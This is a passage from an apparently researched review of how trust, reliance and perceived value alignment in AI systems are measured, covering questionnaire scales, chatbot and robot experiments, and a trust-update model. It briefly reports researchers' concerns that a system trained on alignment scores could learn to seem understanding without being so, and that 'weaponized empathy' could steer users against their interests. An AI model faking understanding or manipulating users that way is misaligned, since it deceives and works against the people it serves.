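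People who could edit the agent's plans were no better at trusting the right ones, contrary to what He and colleagues had expected, and on an alarm-setting task they were slightly worse. Editing helped a little with one flawed plan, for a currency exchange. Nobody who had to accept that plan got a correct result, compared with 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it. But editing also made some good plans worse. On the alarm task, the agent finished correctly for 89 to 95 per cent of people who left its plan alone, but only for 75 to 82 per cent of those who could change it.

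Working on the plan or its execution also made the task more demanding and left people less confident, but scores on Körber's trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups. A trust questionnaire given at the end of the session would therefore not have shown that some participants had corrected the agent while others had watched it work.

GPT-3.5 is long outdated, and agents in 2026 would get most of these tasks right. Users would see fewer flawed plans but have no better way to recognise one. If errors become rarer, people may also get out of the habit of looking for them.

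### What else drives reliance

Patton describes work from the 1990s by Lee and Moray and by Riley, which suggested that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand. Someone who rates a translation program 7 out of 10 and their own French 9 may ignore the program, while someone who rates it 4 and their own French 1 will probably use it, despite trusting it less. In three experiments, using a simulated warehouse and a task of spotting hostile ships, Patton found that the gap between trust and self-confidence was related to how much people used automation. A trust questionnaire alone does not measure self-confidence.

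Workload can also affect reliance. The aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues were more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when their workload was higher, and they handed over some subtasks, such as managing fuel-like resources and tracking a target, more often than others. In Patton's ship-spotting experiments, people's use of automation depended on how demanding they found the task. But a heavier workload doesn't always increase reliance. Patton found only three usable studies that had varied workload and measured both trust and behaviour, and their results conflicted.

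Checking a plan takes effort, so people may accept one just to avoid reading it closely. One participant in He and colleagues' study found the planning stage hard and reported that "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". This person trusted the plans to some degree, but seems to have accepted them partly to save effort.

People sometimes rely on a system they distrust because the alternative is worse or doesn't exist. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a judge who uses COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge may distrust it after a bad experience and still base a sentence on it, because there is nothing else to consult or because using it takes some of the responsibility off the judge.

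Social ease can also make reliance differ from trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students, each lasting 60 to 75 minutes. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering concepts, one written by a person and one by an AI, some correct and some not. They saw the pairs first without labels, and later with labels that were either true or swapped. They also talked about where they go for help.

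The students trusted teaching assistants and instructors but often avoided asking them for fear of being a nuisance or looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it anyway. One student said the AI was terrible at maths but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another knew it made mistakes but liked being able to check its answers privately, without anyone judging.

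Pal and colleagues conclude that students had low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, and had high trust in human experts but relied on them little. The study included only eight students from one field, so it can show that this pattern exists but not how common it is. The researchers also asked students about their habits rather than observing them studying.

A student who checks an AI's answers relies on it in a limited sense, because choosing whom to ask is different from accepting what they say. A student could consult a chatbot every night and reject half of its answers, combining heavy use with a low switch rate. Laboratory studies of AI advice usually measure only acceptance, because the experimenter shows everyone the advice. These studies therefore tend to miss the effects of accessibility and embarrassment, which influence whether people ask in the first place. Employers need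 different measures to learn whether staff will open the program and whether they will believe it.

### Why intentions follow trust more closely

Most of these influences don't affect a reliance intention. Someone who ticks "agree" on a questionnaire isn't tired, short of time or embarrassed to ask a colleague, and saying that they would let an assistant answer their mail commits them to nothing. Their answer therefore depends mostly on their opinion of the system. Some studies can measure only intentions. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, for example, people rated systems from short descriptions and had no system to use.

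People also usually rate their intentions and their trust in one sitting, on similar scales, and some people choose high numbers for everything. Suppose that this habit accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in each score, and that the remaining parts correlate at .15, Patton's average for trust and behaviour. The habit would then raise the correlation between the two scores from .15 to .30 + .70 × .15, or about .41. It doesn't affect logged behaviour, so it wouldn't raise the correlation between behaviour and trust ratings.

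Self-reported behaviour has the same problem as intentions. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people supervising a robot rated their trust and their reliance on the automation after each block of the task. The two ratings rose together in a roughly straight line. The line started at 3.27 on the eleven-point reliance scale, so participants reported some reliance even when they had hardly any trust. Reliance ratings also varied more at low trust, perhaps because people who distrust a system but have to use it differ in how they describe what they did. The relationship between the ratings may reflect how participants behaved, or their wish to give consistent answers to two similar questions asked moments apart.

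Measures of trust and reliance often use overlapping questions. According to *Trusting Robocop*, the ten-item reliance intentions measure began with a four-item trust scale based on Mayer and colleagues' model, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable. The researchers reworded those items to refer to a robot and added six more. The study of the smell of hexanal used this measure, Lyons and Guznov's scale, for trust itself. Because researchers have used the same statements to measure both trust and a consequence of trust, a strong correlation between the two is unsurprising.

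Intentions are still worth measuring for systems that nobody can use yet. The answers are more useful when the question names a specific decision, such as whether the assistant may refuse a student's request without asking first. Researchers can also ask about trust and intentions on different days, so that people are less inclined to make their answers consistent. Later, they can compare both with a log of what each person let the system do.

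## Measuring whether people think a system understands and acts on their values

Long before people delegated tasks to AI, researchers measured perceived value similarity in studies of public agencies. People depend on these agencies but can rarely check their work. Few can tell, for example, whether a forest service is burning undergrowth safely or whether a regulator has tested a pesticide properly. In 1995, Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that people in this position trust an institution if it seems to hold the values they consider important for the matter at hand. They called this salient value similarity.

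Questionnaires based on this idea are short, and respondents typically rate how far an agency shares their values, goals and opinions, thinks as they do and acts as they would. For *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted a model in which similar values lead to trust in the people responsible for a technology, and that trust leads students to see larger benefits and smaller risks. But a single survey can't establish the direction of causation, because people who already trust an agency may assume that it shares their values.

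Cvetkovich and Winter (2003), in *Trust and social representations of the management of threatened and endangered species*, found that trust in the US Forest Service also correlated highly with judgements of shared values. *Seeing Eye-to-Eye on Natural Resource Management* (2004) summarises related studies on topics from watershed protection to visitor fees. But participants in the 2003 study kept raising the question of whether the agency acted on the values they shared with it, which the items didn't cover. The two researchers therefore wrote two more items, one on how often the agency's decisions and actions are consistent with the respondent's values, goals and views, and one on whether the agency has valid reasons when they aren't.

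In *Shared Values and Trust*, Winter and Cvetkovich tested the new items on 89 people from fire-prone communities in a Californian forest. Ratings of shared values, goals and views explained 47 per cent of the variance in trust. Adding the two new items raised this to 58 per cent, and consistency was the strongest single predictor. One reason may be that nearly everyone thought the Forest Service shared their values, so those ratings varied too little to explain much. The participants were volunteers with an unusual interest in the subject, and 93 per cent had already been to a public meeting about wildfires.

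These items come close to the distinction between value understanding and value manifestation, although an agency can share someone's values without understanding that person. The newer scale for AI has no equivalent of the item about valid reasons, but one would be useful. One resident would have trusted a Forest Service employee with their life and blamed "red tape and money constraints" for what didn't get done. Similarly, a mail assistant could correctly predict that its user would grant an extension but lack permission to grant it.

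Some trust questionnaires for robots contain an item about values. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) adapted a questionnaire by Mayer and Davis in which employees rated their managers. One of its three integrity items is "I like the robot's values", so its integrity score partly measures perceived alignment.

### From 1,429 statements to 13

Hegemann and colleagues built the Perceived Value Alignment Scale for any AI system whose behaviour a person can observe. They collected statements from existing questionnaires and narrowed the set in stages.

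| Statements left | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 1,429 | Collected statements from 79 publications |
| 384 | Removed repeats and statements unrelated to alignment |
| 274 | Removed statements that assume a chat or another specific use |
| 106 | Kept those that seven experts rated above 2.5 for relevance, on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| 103 | Dropped three that had little to do with the rest |
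| 15 | Kept those with a strong link to one factor and a weak link to the other |
| 13 | Dropped two more after testing a second sample |

They found the publications by searching for work on people and AI with keywords such as teaming, cooperation and shared understanding. That search was unlikely to find the items about forest services, and most of what it found was about working together. For example, three of the five final statements on value manifestation come from a study of an AI design tool, and the other two from a questionnaire about drivers and automated vehicles.

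None of the 13 statements contains the word "values". Respondents rate outcomes, actions and how much the system seems to understand, and the researcher infers a judgement about values from these ratings. Hegemann and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that people can observe values only through particular choices. But the ratings may capture preferences instead of values, a risk they describe themselves. They cite a review of 94 AI alignment papers, 82 per cent of which treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and their own manifestation items are about preferred outcomes and actions.

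For the first test, people in the US and the UK each watched or read about one of six systems:

- a self-driving car;
- a household robot;
- a photo editor;
- a travel chatbot;
- a chatbot that voiced harmful ideas;
- a care robot that enforced its buyer's health goals against the will of the person in its care.

Participants rated all 106 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The abstract reports 607 participants and the methods section reports 601, but the factor analysis used only the 518 responses that passed screening. For the second sample, the abstract reports 259 people and the methods section reports 296. The confirmatory analysis used 259, although subtracting the 41 exclusions from 296 would leave 255.

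The number of factors was partly a judgement call. One statistical rule gave eight and another gave six, but the researchers chose two because each further factor explained much less variance than the second. They then kept a statement only if its loading was at least .60 on one factor and no more than .20 on the other. This removed 32 statements that were not linked strongly enough to either factor and 56 that were linked to both.

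More than half of the 103 statements therefore reflected both judgements. Experts had considered these statements relevant to value alignment, so people may naturally separate the two judgements less than the final scale suggests. The researchers made the two subscales easier to tell apart by discarding the statements that reflected both.

In the second sample, the researchers dropped one statement that nearly duplicated another and one with a loading of only .27. The remaining 13 statements fitted the two-factor model well (CFI .969, RMSEA .058, SRMR .047), but the researchers had already adjusted the model to these answers, which tends to make the fit look better than it is. They later collected answers to the same scale from another 495 people, and testing the final model on those would have been a stricter test.

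Internal consistency is good. Cronbach's alpha is .905 for the five manifestation items and .890 for the eight understanding items, which implies average correlations between items of about .66 and .50. Neither average is high enough to suggest that the items merely repeat one another.

### One user's score

Suppose the lecturer's mail assistant had granted the thesis extension, as the lecturer wanted, but in a stock email that ignored the student's emergency. The lecturer might then answer as in the table below, which paraphrases the items. The manifestation items describe failures, so researchers reverse-score them by subtracting each answer from 6.

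| Statement | Answer | Score | In short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value manifestation** | | | |
| It prefers a different outcome from mine | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| The way it interpreted my input disappointed me | 1 | 5 | |
| I reject the action it prefers | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| It led me away from what I wanted | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| The outcome did not match my aim | 1 | 5 | |
| **Value understanding** | | | |
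| It understands how its actions affect me | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| It is aware of the meaning in our interaction | 2 | 2 | |
| It understands things as a human would | 3 | 3 | |
| It can put itself in my position | 2 | 2 | |
| It understands the world around us | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| It and I have similar identities | 1 | 1 | |
| It knows why I prefer a certain action | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| It realised that we had different approaches to the goal | 3 | 3 | |

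The lecturer's manifestation score is (4 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 5) / 5, or 4.4, and the understanding score is 18 / 8, or 2.25. The overall score is their average, about 3.3. Averaging all 13 items directly would give 3.1, because the eight understanding items would outweigh the five manifestation items.

This lecturer accepts what the assistant did but doesn't feel understood. The overall score of 3.3 doesn't show this, because someone who scored 3.3 on both subscales would get the same result. Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores. They suggest that a user like this one may need a system that explains itself better or asks more questions. A user with the opposite pattern may have a system that conveys understanding but lacks the ability or permission to act on it. No norms exist yet, so researchers can use the scores to compare systems or points in time but cannot say whether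 3.3 is good.

The researchers also made a six-item form for studies with little time. They used a search algorithm to find the items that best reproduced the full scores in the 777 responses from both samples. The lecturer would score 4.0 for manifestation, 2.3 for understanding and 3.2 overall on this form. The short scores correlate with the full ones at .975 and .951, but the six items are part of the full scale, which inflates these correlations. Alpha falls to .843 for manifestation and .794 for understanding. Nobody has yet tested the short form on people who answered only those six items.

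### How much of it is trust

In the second sample, total trust on Körber's questionnaire correlated at .637 with manifestation and .595 with understanding. The short form's overall score correlated with total trust at .73, so the two shared 53 per cent of their variance. The overall score correlates more strongly with trust than either half does, presumably because the two halves relate to different parts of trust.

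Körber's subscale for reliability and competence, the part closest to cognitive trust, correlated with manifestation at .671 (45 per cent shared variance) and with understanding at .570 (32 per cent). Hegemann and colleagues had expected the correlation with manifestation to be the strongest, since both scores depend on whether the system produces the result the user wants.

They also calculated a ratio that estimates what each correlation would be without random error. The ratio was .759 for reliability and manifestation, and .640 for reliability and understanding. Both are below .85, the strict limit they used for calling two measures distinct. So people can distinguish whether a system is competent from whether it did what they wanted, but in these scenes the two judgements mostly went together.

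The researchers write that manifestation was consistently more closely related to trust than understanding was, but their error-adjusted figures support this for only two of Körber's six subscales, reliability and predictability. Understanding had the stronger link with the other four, including the developers' intentions (.577 against .475) and familiarity with similar systems (.345 against .236). People who feel understood by a system may think better of the company behind it, or the pattern may come from the wording of the items.

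### Two judgements or two kinds of wording

All five manifestation items are worded negatively, and all eight understanding items are worded positively. The researchers started with one positively worded manifestation item, about being able to influence the system's decisions, but dropped it because of its loading of .27. The two factors could therefore be partly an effect of wording. The same doubt applies to the split between trust and distrust that Scharowski and colleagues found in the Jian scale.

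Because of the scoring, a habit of agreeing or disagreeing with statements can look like an opinion about the system. Someone who gives every statement a 4 scores 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, like a user who feels understood but thinks the system failed to act on their values. Someone who gives every statement a 2 scores 2 for understanding and 4 for manifestation. This is close to the lecturer's profile, and none of the lecturer's 13 raw answers was above 3. From the scores alone, a researcher could not tell whether such a person accepts the outcome without feeling understood or tends to disagree with statements. Removing long runs of identical answers, as Hegemann and colleagues did, catches the most extreme cases but not a mild tendency.

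The links with Körber's subscales mostly fit a wording effect too. He reverses some items on reliability and predictability, where manifestation had the stronger link, but none on the developers' intentions, familiarity or overall trust, where understanding had the stronger link.

The published results also imply that the two alignment scores correlate at roughly .3 to .5, if they vary about equally. Each half of the scale would then be more closely related to trust than to the other half. That would be odd for two parts of a single judgement, but the opposite wording of the two halves would produce it by lowering the correlation between them. It could also mean that feeling understood and getting the right outcome are separate judgements, in which case their average has no clear meaning.

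There is some evidence against a pure wording effect. Hegemann and colleagues showed some people a better version of a scene and others a worse version of the same scene, and analysed 658 responses. The table gives the difference between the two versions in standard deviations.

| Better and worse version | Manifestation | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Car waits for oncoming traffic, or makes a risky turn | 0.81 | 0.24 |
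| Chatbot plans a trip to London in England, or in Ontario | 0.96 | 0.45 |

Scores on the manifestation subscale changed two to three times as much as scores on the understanding subscale. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, good and bad AI changed trust and distrust by almost equal amounts. If the two alignment subscales differed only in wording, they should also have changed by similar amounts. Wording could still contribute to the difference, because negative items might be more sensitive to failures.

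As with the Jian scale, researchers could settle the question by phrasing each idea both positively and negatively, adding items such as "The outcome was what I wanted" and "It misunderstood why this matters to me".

### Bad values or plain mistakes

The scenes also make it hard to tell a conflict of priorities from a mistake. In one, a traveller asks for a cheap holiday in London and the chatbot plans a trip to Ontario. The chatbot picked the wrong city and also ignored the request for a budget trip, which is closer to a conflict of priorities, but the two faults always came together. In another, a car makes a risky turn. It may have put speed above safety, or it may have misjudged the gap in the traffic.

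Both comparisons therefore varied competence at least as much as values. They show that the scale responds when a system does badly, but a trust questionnaire would too. To show that it responds to values in particular, the researchers would need two systems that work equally well but have different priorities. For example, both chatbots could find the right London and stay within budget, but one could choose the cheapest hotel and the other a more expensive one near the sights. If the scale measures alignment, travellers who care most about price should score the first chatbot higher, and those who care most about convenience should score the second higher. Both groups should still rate the two chatbots as equally competent.

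Rating a system from a video or a text also made some items hard to answer. People who watched the car had to say whether the way it interpreted their input disappointed them, though they had given it none. Those who read the travel chat had to imagine that the request for a budget trip was theirs. Their answers may reflect what they thought a typical user would want, but the scale is meant to measure whether a system fits the respondent's own values.

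The understanding items also depend on what people believe about machines in general. Several describe something close to a human mind, such as seeing things as a person would or having an identity similar to the user's. Someone who thinks no software understands anything will give low ratings even to an assistant that gets every priority right, while a person who readily sees minds in machines may rate a charming assistant highly even if it gets them wrong. Respondents can answer the older value-similarity items, which compare their priorities with an agency's, without deciding whether the agency has a mind.

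Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might one day use the scale to train AI systems, by having another model fill it in from a transcript or by predicting users' answers. They warn that a system trained this way may learn to appear to understand users without actually doing so, and they recommend combining the scores with measures of behaviour.

### Comparing impressions with a person's own account

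In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) collected data to compare with users' impressions. Their Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit uses interviews and interactive displays and does not produce a single score. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through their own networks to chat with a bot called Day for about a month. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They instructed it to behave like a curious friend, and the instructions did not mention values. On average, each person sent it 159 messages over 24 days.

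Participants also filled in a 57-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. Each item describes what matters to some person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Three items cover each of 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for nature. Researchers subtract a respondent's average across all 57 items from each value's score. If someone averages 4.5 overall and 5 for achievement, the achievement score is +0.5. This removes the effect of giving high or low numbers to everything and shows which values matter most to the person. The Perceived Value Alignment Scale has no such correction.

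An AI then answered the same 57 items on each participant's behalf, using only the chat logs. Participants judged three sets of results in an interview of about two hours.

The first was a map of topics from participants' own chats, with the AI's reasons for linking them to parts of their lives. Participants agreed fairly strongly that the map represented their values accurately, with an average rating of 3.95 out of 5. Some pointed out that it covered only what they had talked about, and one compared it to the moon because people on Earth see only one side.

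For the second task, participants rated answers that an AI had written as if it were them. Two of the five questions were about wealth and community, and the other three were questions that each participant would use to decide whether to befriend someone. They saw four unlabelled answers to each and rated how much each was "like me", from 1 to 6. For the personal questions, the averages were:

- 4.83 for answers based on the chats;
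- 4.62 for answers based on the participant's value questionnaire;
- 3.70 for answers based on randomly chosen values;
- 2.27 for answers written to be the participant's opposite.

The answers based on random values scored slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and some participants said that they were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone. People can apparently recognise themselves in an answer that contains no information about them. Answers based on a month of chatting had only a small advantage over those based on 57 questionnaire items. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings mix whether an answer took the participant's position with whether it sounded like them. One participant found that the answers based on chats contained the "exact words" she uses, which would raise the rating whatever the answer said about her values.

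In the third task, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from their own questionnaire and which from the AI. Fifteen chose their own and five chose the AI's. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another attributed her preference to a Korean habit of choosing middle answers, and thought the AI's bolder answers suited her better. A person's own questionnaire is therefore an imperfect measure of their values.

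### What the 13 people believed

After the interviews, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, but only 7 agreed that AI systems can have them. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) compares this distinction to a thermometer, which shows the temperature but doesn't feel warmth.

Some of the 13 people who held this belief at the end may also have held it at the start. Participants answered the same question before the study, but the largest change that Yun and colleagues report was on a different question, about whether chatbots help people understand their own thoughts and feelings. The study had no comparison group that chatted with a bot without seeing the maps and charts. The 13 were also answering a question about AI in general, so any of them could have agreed with it and still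 thought that Day had misread them.

Although 18 of the 20 participants considered the topic map accurate, 17 worried about companies using such technology to build profiles of people's values. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for a system that understands what matters to someone and uses it to steer them. Such a system could score highly on measures of value understanding while working against its user's interests.

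### How accurate the AI was

The AI's answers matched the participants' own exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would be within a point of each other 44 per cent of the time, and guessing 4 for everything would do better than that if most people answered between 3 and 5. The AI did better than random guessing, but it is less clear how much of that came from knowing the individual.

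Weighted kappa is a more demanding measure. It is 0 when two sets of ratings agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | .48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | .41 |
| Caring for nature | 36.5% | 69.8% | .26 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | .11 |
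| A secure society | 20.6% | 54.0% | .08 |
| Protecting one's public image | 19.0% | 50.8% | .07 |
| Freedom of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | .01 |

For freedom of thought, the AI's ratings were within a point three-quarters of the time, but kappa was almost zero, meaning the ratings did not distinguish people who valued it more from those who valued it less. This could happen if nearly everyone in the group valued thinking for themselves and the AI gave nearly everyone a high rating. For humility, the ratings were within a point less often but distinguished people better. Kappa averaged about .25 across all 19 values.

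Yun and colleagues also report a moderate correlation of about .58 between the AI's value scores and the participants' own. Some of that correlation probably comes from values that people share. Most people rate caring for friends above having power over others, so an AI that gave everyone the same typical profile would still achieve a positive correlation. A fair test would check whether the AI's guesses about each participant match that person's own scores better than a typical profile does, or better than its guesses about somebody else do. Newer models would probably infer more from the same chats, but the same test would still be necessary.

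Many of the errors came from the AI assuming that participants didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One participant rated living in a secure country 5 out of 6, but the AI rated it 2 because he had never brought it up. Other errors came from reading too much into small details. The AI inferred that another participant cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It also rated a participant's wish to avoid shame at 6 because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist. She rated it 3 and said she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

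Participants could read the AI's reasons for each answer, and the reasons sometimes changed their minds. When the man who had rated national security 5 saw the explanation for the AI's 2, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded him to give up a value he holds. Either way, he agreed with the AI more, though its inferences hadn't changed. If he had rated its understanding then, the score would have reflected both how persuasive the explanation was and how accurately the AI had inferred his values. Researchers can separate these effects by recording people's values and their first judgement of the system before showing any explanations, then asking about the values again a few weeks later.

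## Experiments that change a system's values and measure trust

Asking people whether a system shares their values shows only what they think of it. To find out whether changing the system's values would change their trust, researchers have to build systems with different priorities and compare how people respond, which they rarely do. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed value alignment research and found only two studies in which people explored parts of a system, or interacted with one, so that researchers could assess alignment. Researchers in Delft and Michigan have made two of the most direct attempts to link a system's values to trust. Both found higher trust where values seemed to match, but in both studies the advice people received changed along with the values behind it.

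### Five advisers and a hostage

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, asked 89 people, aged 22 to 32, to imagine rescuing a hostage from a building. Participants first filled in a questionnaire, based on Schwartz's theory of values, that covered ten values. The researchers ranked each person's values and assigned them in pairs to five chatbot advisers. The first adviser promoted the participant's two most important values, the second promoted the next two, and so on.

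The advisers were scripted texts on a web page, and participants saw them in random order. Each adviser reported finding traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. The rest of its message expressed its values. For example, an adviser that promoted security and self-direction told the participant to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but let the participant choose equipment and tactics.

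After each message, participants rated how similar the adviser's values were to their own, using items from Siegrist and colleagues' work on public agencies. They also rated their trust in general, the adviser's benevolence, and their willingness to depend on it. Mehrotra and colleagues left out competence because all five advisers had the same information about the building. Their results therefore concern trust in a broad sense rather than cognitive trust.

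Ratings of similarity should have fallen steadily from the first adviser to the fifth, but participants rated the second and third advisers as more similar to themselves than the first. Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that their manipulation had failed and ignored the five categories in the rest of the analysis.

The researchers suspect that the questionnaire measured what people value in life, while participants judged the advisers by what matters in a hostage rescue. Among people who preferred the second adviser, the first had most often promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement, and the second had most often promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. Someone who values independence most may still want an adviser that puts safety first in a building with gunpowder in it. Participants may also have interpreted the messages differently than the researchers intended. The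 three people who wrote the messages needed three rounds of revision to agree on which values each message expressed.

### What two ratings from one person can show

Rated similarity and trust had a rank correlation of .46, which compares the order of the ratings and tends to be lower than an ordinary correlation. In a regression, rated similarity accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in trust, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about .55. Knowing the similarity rating helped only moderately in predicting trust. Predictions were typically off by about one point on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.2 points when guessing the average for everyone.

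The correlation suggests that people don't judge trust and shared values independently. All five advisers gave the same facts, so if participants had cared only about the facts, there would have been no reason for the two ratings to rise together.

Like Siegrist and colleagues' survey, it can't show that similar values caused the trust, since participants who trusted an adviser may have assumed that it shared their values. The messages also gave different advice, some of which may have been better for a hostage rescue, and better advice might have raised both ratings separately.

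Rating habits probably inflated the correlation too, because the analysis pooled 436 pairs of ratings from people who each rated up to five advisers. Comparing each person's ratings with their own average would remove this effect.

One result does compare advisers within each person: when participants chose one adviser to take into the building at the end, about 72 per cent chose the one they had rated highest for similarity and trust. Rating habits alone can't produce that pattern, although people may have wanted their choice to be consistent with the ratings they had just given. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42 per cent mentioned shared values, and one wrote that the adviser "thinks the same way as me". Another 23 per cent said the advice was balanced, which is praise for the plan rather than for the adviser's values.

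Mehrotra and colleagues write that their hypothesis, that similar values increase trust, "can be partially accepted". That conclusion is generous, because the study could have tested cause and effect only by assigning values to advisers, and the assignment failed.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had more success with opinions. They had 1,000 people chat for three to five minutes with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5 about a topic such as whether space exploration is worth the money. Participants gave their own opinions beforehand, and the researchers randomly instructed the assistant to argue for or against, so whether it agreed with a participant was random. People rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, as well as warmer, more persuasive and more competent.

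The higher competence ratings matter for research on cognitive trust because the same model argued both sides, and people thought it more able when it agreed with them. This may not be pure favouritism, since people tend to find arguments weak when they think the conclusion is wrong. Sharing an opinion is also not the same as sharing values, since two people who both care about scientific knowledge can disagree about whether a Mars mission is the best way to get it.

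Eder and colleagues also made the assistant either extroverted or introverted. Matching its personality to the user's had little or no benefit, and introverted participants rated the introverted assistant as less trustworthy and less competent.

### A robot that weighs health against time

In the hostage study, each adviser's values were fixed before the conversation. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang (2023) instead tested a robot that learned a person's priorities during a task and adopted them. They ran two experiments with a total of 54 University of Michigan students.

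Each student played a soldier in a video game and searched 40 buildings for gunmen. A drone scanned each building and reported the chance of a threat. The robot then advised the student whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. This robot was only a recommendation program within the game, and the student made the final decision. Using the vehicle took about 15 extra seconds, but if the soldier went in without it and there was a gunman inside, the soldier lost 5 points of health. The students had to finish quickly and protect the soldier's health, and nobody told them how to balance the two goals.

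After each building, the students saw what had happened and rated how much they trusted the robot's recommendations on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers paused the mission clock while students answered. Every student completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot, and the order of the versions varied.

The researchers represent priorities with one number, the health weight w, which lies between 0 and 1. Whatever is left over is the weight on time. The cost of a decision is

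cost = w × health loss + (1 − w) × time loss

This is a narrow notion of values. In Hegemann and colleagues' terms, a trade-off between health and time in one game is closer to a preference than to a broad guiding priority such as fairness.

### How different priorities come to look like mistakes

After each building, the robot updates its estimate of the person's trust based on whether its advice succeeded. Advice succeeds if following it would have left the person no worse off than doing the opposite, given what turned out to be inside. The researchers compare the two outcomes using the person's own weights, not the robot's.

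*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on the same project, describes computer simulations in which an injury counts as a health loss of 10 and using the armoured vehicle counts as a time loss of 10. Suppose there is a gunman inside and the robot advises using the vehicle. For someone with a health weight of 0.7 and a time weight of 0.3, following the advice gives a weighted loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and ignoring it gives 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the advice was a success. For someone with these weights reversed, following it gives 7 and ignoring it gives 3, so the same advice was a failure.

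The table shows all four possible situations for these two people.

| Situation | Advice | Health weight 0.7 | Health weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunman inside | Use armour | Success (3 against 7) | Failure (7 against 3) |
| Gunman inside | Go in directly | Failure (7 against 3) | Success (3 against 7) |
| Nobody inside | Use armour | Failure (3 against 0) | Failure (7 against 0) |
| Nobody inside | Go in directly | Success (0 against 3) | Success (0 against 7) |

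The two people disagree only when there is a gunman inside. In an empty building, armour wastes time whatever someone's priorities are.

The rule for turning successes and failures into trust comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), by Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang. It treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve whose shape depends on two quantities, α and β. The average of the distribution is

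trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The starting values and the amounts added differ from person to person, so the model can represent someone who starts out suspicious or who loses more trust than most people after a failure.

Suppose a person starts with α = 3 and β = 2, a success adds 1 to α, and a failure adds 2 to β. Trust starts at 3/5, or .60. One success would raise it to 4/6, or .67, and one failure would lower it to 3/7, or .43. Later events have less effect because α and β have grown. After 20 successes and 5 failures, trust is 23/35, or .66, and another failure lowers it only to .62.

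Suppose the robot never advises armour and 23 of the 40 buildings contain gunmen. A person with a health weight of 0.3 counts 40 successes, which gives a trust of 43/45, or .96. A person with a health weight of 0.7 counts 17 successes and 23 failures, which gives 20/68, or .29. Their trust differs even though both received the same advice and saw the same results, because in this model people experience a difference in values as poor performance.

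Some evidence suggests that trust follows successes and failures in this way. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people searched 100 buildings in an earlier version of the game. The model's predictions of their trust ratings were typically off by about .13 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers fitted the model to each person's first 20 ratings and then updated it every five buildings. Trust ratings often change slowly, so predicting that the next few would equal the last one might have worked nearly as well.

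The model also fitted some people better than others. "Oscillators", as the researchers call them, changed their ratings too sharply for the model to predict. "Disbelievers" gave low ratings throughout and had expected less of automation from the start. The study supports the idea that trust follows results, but it didn't estimate each person's own weights, so it doesn't test what happens when people value the results differently.

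### How the robot infers a person's priorities

To learn a person's health weight, the robot works backwards from their decisions. In the model, a person whose trust is t takes the robot's advice with probability t. Otherwise they weigh the options themselves and may still choose the same action, with probability p. The total probability of accepting the advice is

t + (1 − t) × p

If a person's trust is .6 and they would have chosen the recommended action half the time anyway, they will accept the advice with probability .6 + .4 × .5 = .8. The acceptance rate is therefore higher than the person's trust.

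The value of p depends on the person's priorities. It is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−κd))

where d is how much lower the expected cost of the advised action is, and κ is how consistently the person picks the cheaper option. At κ = 0 they choose at random.

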